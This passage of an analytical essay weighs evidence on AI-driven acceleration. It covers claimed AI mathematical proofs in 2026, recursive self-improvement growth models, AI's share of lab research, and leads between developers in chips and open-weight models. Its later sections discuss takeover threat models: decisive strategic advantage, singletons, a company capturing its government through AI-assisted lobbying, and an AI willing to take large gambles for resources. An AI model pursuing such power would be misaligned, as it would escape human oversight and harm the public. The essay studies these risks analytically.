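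None of this rules out a sudden transformation. An advance equal to two years of progress would not count as a discontinuity, but it might let an AI reliably complete a 500-step job that it used to fail almost every time.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

That may be roughly what happened in mathematics. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September. On 6 October it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On 26 October it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

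On the same day OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial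 intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, December 2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and by the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between September and November, AI settled Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and half of the Yang–Mills problem. At the earlier rate of one problem in 26 years, those two and a half problems would have taken roughly 65 years, which makes this a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts would probably not call it robust, because one earlier solution is too few to establish a trend. The jump also took several separate proofs.

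A numerical record gives a slightly better baseline. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how rich its rational solutions are. The highest known rank was at least 24 in 2000, 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024. AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). That increase of three would have taken 54 years at the pace of 2006 to 2024, or about 14 years at the pace of 2000 to 2024. By either measure, it would count as a moderate discontinuity if one advance had produced it. Yet Quanta framed the race as showing AI's limits in its headline, since the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 and did not settle whether ranks can grow for ever.

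Inside OpenAI the change seems to have felt abrupt. Pachocki writes that the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. That loss was at most a few years ahead of the old trend. The most natural explanation is that solving a famous open problem requires a very long series of correct steps, and a proof with one gap is worth little. A model could therefore improve for years without producing anything a mathematician would want, then solve one problem after another.

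The autumn's results weaken the claim that gradual progress in AI must have gradual effects, though I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would require more.

### Which measure matters to society

Loss, index scores and time horizons are useful to forecasters, but people outside the field need results, such as finished work for a client or an effective treatment for a patient. For most purposes, the most useful measure is the share of whole tasks that a model completes to the standard of the person who needs them done.

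On that measure, progress outside mathematics is fast but incomplete. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete rose from 23% to 46%, where task length is the time a person would need. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These gains are large for seven months, and about what we would expect from the middle rows of the table of 50-step jobs. Even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index did not meet its employee standard when Hong tested them on the group's own work.

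Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing every month. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. METR's own November update supports part of this. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

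Naam's evidence counts against the idea that AI is about to do everything at once. It is weaker evidence about whether real work will change suddenly later, because one would also expect low success on long, messy tasks shortly before a threshold. The success rate alone would not show that a threshold was near until it started to climb.

That makes planning difficult. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, a developer would go from 0.76 to that range in five or six months. Pachocki says he doesn't know what those abilities will be, and that today's tests may not measure them.

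## Would AI that improves AI turn steady progress into a jump?

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving AI. If AI took over that work, each improvement would also produce a better researcher, and progress could speed up without more people or more chips. Economists who have modelled this process, known as recursive self-improvement, find that it could lead to what I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, but that the speed-up could also fade.

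Most tasks don't feed back in this way. A perfect translation system would improve translation once, and a million similarly narrow systems would not speed up AI research. A system that could do AI research would improve itself and eventually the systems used for everything else, so it could matter more than any number of systems that can't.

### When research labour grows with AI

Economists often describe research with a formula that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply to AI. *A* is the quality of AI software, such as how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to

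*L*^*λ* · *A*^(−*b*)

As with teams of agents, λ measures how much extra workers speed up progress. The other exponent, *b*, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.4, the same researchers make progress 24% more slowly each time *A* doubles. AI companies have made up for this partly by hiring. Their staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

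A tool that doubles every researcher's output has the same effect as doubling the staff. At λ = 0.6, this makes progress 1.5 times as fast, but the speedup happens only once, and ideas keep getting harder to find.

If AI does all the research, *L* no longer depends on hiring. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to

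*A*^(*λ* − *b*)

Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than *b* and slows down if λ is smaller. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that *A* takes a year to double the first time.

| | *b* = 0.4 | *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | 15% faster | 13% slower |
| Time for the second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 42 months |
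| Time for all ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |

With *b* at 0.4, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. Real progress would hit physical limits before then, but it could be extremely fast for a while. With *b* at 0.8, software still becomes a thousand times better, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Near the threshold, growth speeds up or slows down only slightly. With *b* at 0.55, it would speed up by about 4% with each doubling.

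As long as people must still do a tenth of the research, AI can increase research labour at most tenfold, as in the ten-task job.

### How strong the loop might be after full automation

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million full-time AI researchers, though they think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI's chips could generate by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model used on research tasks that take a person up to eight hours. At λ = 0.6, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would make progress about 250 times as fast.

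That would be a jump by almost any standard, but the figure assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, and that all the chips now serving OpenAI's customers would run it instead. And if the previous model could already do most of the research, much of the gain would have come earlier.

Whether progress would keep speeding up after that depends on λ and *b*. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill from three areas of AI research, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for *b*. At those values, doubling the labour would multiply the pace of progress by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, and each doubling of *A* would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

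A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means two researchers achieve more than twice as much as one, while Ord's estimate of λ for teams of agents is between 0.5 and 0.7. One likely reason for the high figure is that computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to the researchers came from the added computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

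We can estimate the ratio λ/*b* from past growth rates better than we can estimate either number alone, and growth speeds up only if this ratio is above 1. If λ is really 0.6 but the ratio is the same, *b* is 0.43, and progress takes about three years to become ten times as fast. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90% range includes values below 1, and one of those ranges runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The evidence therefore favours acceleration but is far from establishing it.

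Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that the loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in the later *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added that the size of an explosion also depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start and how far software is from its ultimate limits. Both papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

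The formula also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are ten of them or ten billion. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article for Epoch AI. Sending more engineers into a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

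Trammell argues that only a limited number of researchers can work usefully at any given time. Better tools, such as a good simulator of the factory or better software for coordinating agents, can raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, full automation speeds up progress but doesn't keep accelerating it.

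Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. But copies also share biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The small agents that Wang and colleagues tested did worse in teams of 100 than in teams of 64, so the present limit may be low, at least for weak models. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, to see at what size extra agents stop helping.

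### Would research run out of chips?

Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea, so research needs chips as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Suppose labour and chips matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. With a fixed number of chips, 100 times as many AI researchers produce only ten times as much effort. This halves the effective λ in the growth formula from 0.6 to 0.3. With *b* at 0.4, progress that would have sped up slows down instead. If chips and labour can't replace each other at all, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use.

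The main reply is that better algorithms also let each experiment use less compute. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments each time *A* doubles, both inputs grow with *A* and the exponent goes back to 0.6. But this works only if experiments can stay small. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, every gain in efficiency goes into bigger experiments and the number of experiments doesn't rise.

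Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that they have to, since researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. But some ideas, such as the transformer, bring only small gains until they are used with a lot of computing power.

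In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI labs responded to changes in the relative price of labour and chips between 2014 and 2024, to see how easily labs replace one with the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A lab could learn more by randomly giving its teams different amounts of labour and computing, but that would be expensive.

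Training time could be another bottleneck. A large training run can take three months or more, and more chips can't always shorten it, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones. If each generation of models kept taking that long, a tenfold increase in pace would require roughly ten times as much progress per generation. Developers could partly avoid this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training. Eth and Davidson also think there are ways around both slow training and expensive experiments.

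A shortage of data may be less serious for AI research than for other work, because agents can test a change to an algorithm and see at once whether it helped. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that today's algorithms need enormous amounts of data, but that automated researchers would replace them before anyone used AI to automate the rest of the economy. That seems reasonable for programming, but in biology much of the data comes from slow experiments on living things.

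### How much research AI does now

OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, but that figure is an average of widely differing results. The table combines OpenAI's figures with further results reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

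| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

To improve AI without people, an AI agent would have to do every step of the work itself. Suppose a project requires it to build an environment, launch a training run, monitor it and write the code to run the finished model. If success at each step were independent, the agent would complete the whole project only 2% of the time.

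The rise from 23% in March also overstates how much the agents improved if researchers got better at choosing which tasks to give them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this possibility. OpenAI's researchers also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully between January and July.

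People still come up with most of the ideas for new AI models. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. The models came only two months apart, so this may be changing quickly. One researcher told OpenAI they had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

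Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues put the figure for March at 1%. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't show that AI led the most important quarter of the work. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of at most 1.35 times. Naam points out that Anthropic's chart shows no research tasks in the fully autonomous category.

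Claude may be getting better at deciding what to try. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice of next step was better than the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025. Research consists largely of such choices, so this is more relevant to the loop of AI improving AI than how much code Claude writes.

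None of these figures measures progress directly. OpenAI reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two may not be strictly comparable.

### Anthropic's faster progress

METR found a larger acceleration, roughly twofold, at Anthropic. After examining the company's data for 11 weeks, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though METR considers that number very uncertain.

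AI achieved this mostly as an assistant. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true, research at λ = 0.6 would be 4.4 times as fast, unless something else held it back. METR gives these polls very little weight. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

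A more modest estimate comes from a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team. If the remaining 60% with agents is worth as much as the full team without agents, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but researchers had to consider what they would lose when they answered it.

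METR's result shows that AI speeds up AI research, but not that the loop can sustain itself, which would require progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. At λ = 0.6, progress doubles in speed if effective research labour rises 3.2-fold, and one good generation of coding assistants might achieve that without leading to another speed-up. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, and the index covers mostly work that is easy to check. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

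### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how strong the loop has to be to sustain itself. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into research have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points must then at least double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

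So far the gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

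Naam concluded in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Much of the gap between this and the other estimate may come from how much people trust researchers' self-reports. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop that weak means AI has made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the loop about three and a half to seven times too weak.

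Naam is sceptical partly because AI models do worse in real research than benchmarks suggest. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas an extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol would reach that rate on tasks of about four hours.

The estimates answer different questions:

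| Source | Situation considered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Full automation, with ways around slow training and costly experiments | A runaway loop is possible |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation, with past returns to research and no other bottleneck | Progress ten times as fast in about 1.5 years |
| Trammell | Full automation, with a limit on parallel work | An explosion could come later or not at all |
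| Cunningham and colleagues | Research with the AI of early 2026 | At most 9% per point, when 15% is needed |
| Naam | The loop as of September 2026 | Five to ten times too weak |
| METR | Anthropic in October 2026 | Progress about twice as fast, mostly because of AI |

Eth and Davidson ask what happens after AI takes over all the research, while Naam mainly measures a feedback loop that still depends on people. Both could be right, because a loop that is five times too weak while people do the hardest part can become strong enough once AI does that part too. The estimates for full automation differ mainly in whether they include limits from chips, time or coordination once labour is plentiful.

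In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution. But he thinks weak links such as clinical trials will keep economic growth below what many people in Silicon Valley predict, however fast AI research becomes.

### One strong system or all of them

Many AIs could drive the loop together, because in the growth formula doubling the number of AI researchers has the same effect as doubling each one's productivity. But extra copies seem to be a poor substitute for ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite older studies which imply that one extra point on the index is equivalent to about 16% to 35% more copies of a model. A ten-point improvement is then equivalent to 4.5 to 20 times as many copies, and at the recent rate models improve by ten points in less than a year. Chan and colleagues add that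 even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case no number of copies would be enough.

If λ is greater than *b*, the loop also widens the gap in ability between companies. Suppose two companies have the same chips and have both automated their research, but one is six months behind. It follows the same path as the leader, so it stays six months behind. But once progress is ten times as fast, six months of progress equals five years at today's pace. If λ is smaller than *b*, the delay stays the same but the gap in ability shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that small differences in skill between companies could turn into large differences in power.

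This calculation assumes that companies learn nothing from each other. If the leader sells its best model, rivals can use it for their own research, and a published method helps everyone. Companies currently keep some of their models and methods to themselves. Anthropic's fastest progress is in models it has not released. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that the company had removed details of what was driving the speed-up, partly because they might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That suggests the methods would work at other companies.

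The loop may also improve some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. An AI improved this way could become very good at shortening training runs, which speeds up the loop, without getting much better at running a hospital.

Progress could also stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Outsiders would find its first months hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion.

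Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology, accepts that recursive self-improvement could make that view wrong. But he argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* also expects the automation of AI research to happen without a single recognisable event. The formula is consistent with this, since growth barely changes when λ overtakes *b* and the large differences come several doublings later.

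On balance, the loop of AI improving AI favours strong systems over weak ones, because a better researcher seems to be worth many copies of a worse one. It favours a single leader only if the returns to research are high enough and the leader can keep its methods and best models to itself.

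## Would the first strong system stay ahead long enough to matter?

The power the first strong AI gives its owner depends on how soon rivals match it. At the extreme, the owner would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all rivals. The owner could use that advantage to set up a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can defeat any threat to its position and control major matters such as taxation and territory.

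Bostrom thought that a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, would probably form eventually. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that did little except keep the peace. He listed a decisive lead in AI as one route to a singleton. The leader could use its technology to stop anyone else from catching up, and then it would hardly matter whether its original lead had been a month or a decade.

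The holder of such an advantage might not use it. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years after the Second World War and did not conquer the world. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, such a war would have done too much moral, economic, political and human harm. Dialogue Review reports that Bostrom doubts similar restraints would hold back an AI. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it. An AI that valued resources strictly in proportion to their quantity would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it at slightly better odds.

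### From a lead in time to a lead in power

Once research runs ten times as fast, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. A rival six months behind would be like a company trying to compete with today's language models using only those of late 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

But the five-year figure depends on what the rival does in the meantime:

| What happens | Lead, in progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
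|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 6 months | 6 months |
| Both speed up tenfold, the rival six months later | 5 years | 6 months |
| Both speed up tenfold at the same moment | 6 months | 18 days |
| Only the leader speeds up, for a year | 9.5 years | 9.5 years at the old pace |

A lead in AI could become economic power if AI did most work, because whoever could run the most AI would have the most labour. Zvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* explains that a lead could also become military power through drone swarms or cyberweapons. The leader would still have to build the drones, so the bottlenecks that slow AI's economic effects would slow its military effects too, though cyberweapons need much less manufacturing.

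In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead could be decisive even if capability never jumped. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast, and argued that the strongest country of the industrial era could on several occasions have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead would be worth the same 30 years, and at 100 times, a lead of 0.3 years would be. A six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

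The leader could stay ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world, because it could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries private. It would always have more ideas than any single rival. Kokotajlo expected that companies could keep such secrets for long enough. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its first bomb. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress was gradual.

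He later withdrew the core of this argument, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. Published research acts like that wind, so if a leader depends on it, its lead in time will shrink as everyone speeds up.

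A leader's ability to stay ahead depends partly on how much of its progress comes from its own secrets. Suppose it starts six months ahead, its progress becomes ten times as fast, and its rival makes no private discoveries. If a tenth of the leader's progress comes from its own secrets, the rival is only about two months behind after a year. If three-tenths does, the rival is about four months behind, which is equal to three and a half years of progress at the old pace. This fits Kokotajlo's revised guess that a company with 30% of the strategically important research at the start would probably have enough to keep a lead that matters.

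Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but found this far less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over its own government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, without having to fight it.

### How large leads are now

The usual argument against a lasting lead is that rivals would have AI almost as good. *Soft-hard takeoff* attributes this view to Christiano, and it follows from his argument that slightly worse systems come first. Trade and theft also spread technology. Kokotajlo writes that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. Selling products helps rivals copy them, but a leader that doesn't sell gives up income it could spend on research.

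Leads between the top developers have recently been short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after GPT-4 lost first place on Epoch AI's index in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Even if research ran ten times as fast, a seven-week lead would equal only about 16 months of progress at the old pace.

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is another useful measure. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so once one has an ability, no company or government has that ability exclusively. Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models on its index, and its *Open-weight models* adds results for hacking and for reasoning about furniture assembly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute.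 Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives an estimate by Mozilla, a nonprofit that campaigns for open models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives the newest figures, by the engineer Sebastian Raschka.

| What was compared | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
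| Length of task completed, Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Scores on release day, Raschka | May 2024 to December 2026 | About 2 to 6 months |

The four-month figure favors open models because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Open models also seem to lag further on private tests, whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers tune them for public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

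Most of the best open models are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that an American government agency placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and saw the gap widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that export controls and action against copying could widen the gap to nine months.

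### A large lead in chips, a small one in time

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that used Epoch AI's data.

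Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so Colossus 2 would equal about 1.2 million H100s. Two estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total in April at the equivalent of 2.7 and 2.8 million H100s, so one American site may have more than 40% as much computing power as all of China had then.

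*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports one explanation for why such an advantage gives a lead of only about seven months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that American developers use 16 times as much computing power for training as their Chinese rivals, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It also estimated that distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about half of that lead. The 13-month estimate seems plausible, because if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 16-fold advantage equals about 14 months of growth. Doubling the advantage would add less than four months.

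The chip gap also depends on export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. Without imported chips, China would struggle to catch up. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

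### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on abilities that cost the stronger model's developer a great deal to create. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale".

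The Chinese and American governments disagree about whether distillation is wrong. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An American official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Institute for Progress's estimate is compatible with either view. Closing half of a 13-month gap is a large effect, but other factors must explain why a country with so few chips would be only 13 months behind without distillation.

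Distillation isn't itself illegal. American developers accuse their rivals of breaking terms of service, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's parameters, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Anthropic argues that stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would profit from weaker competitors, but its estimate is consistent with the think tank's 13 months. If research were ten times as fast, such a lead could equal 10 to 20 years of progress at the old pace.

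### What could widen a lead

A developer can't distil a model that it has no access to, so a company's best models are much harder to copy if it keeps them to itself, as OpenAI did with the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. All the measured lags compare only models that outsiders can test, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the true gap may be larger for this reason.

Cost keeps most competitors out. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, and judged that three of them had achieved little with the money. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two well-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also found that the five largest American cloud companies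 owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Large developers can also spread the cost of training over more customers. If a model costs $5 billion to train, a company with a billion users has to recover $5 from each, while a company with 100 million has to recover $50. This would favour a single winner if customers stayed with one developer, but they can easily switch models. Naam argues in *Plural AI* (2026) that language models lack the lock-in that helped Microsoft dominate operating systems.

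Cheap models make switching attractive. In one set of tests reported in Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, the average job cost $2.75 on Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 on the slightly less capable Kimi K3 and $0.04 on DeepSeek's best model. @IT reports that Chinese models' share of companies' token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. But token use is a poor guide to income, since closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. A leader can probably survive on customers who need the best model, as long as cheaper models don't become good enough for their work too.

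### What governments do with a lead

In June 2026 the American government treated individual AI models as important enough to restrict. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

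The order is evidence of what officials feared, but it doesn't prove that either model could have been decisive. It supports Christiano's view that a country is more likely than a company to hold a decisive advantage, because a government can suspend a company's commercial lead. But a government can't suspend access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Hindustan Times suggests that unpredictable access to American models is pushing customers towards Chinese ones, so controls meant to protect a lead may help erode it.

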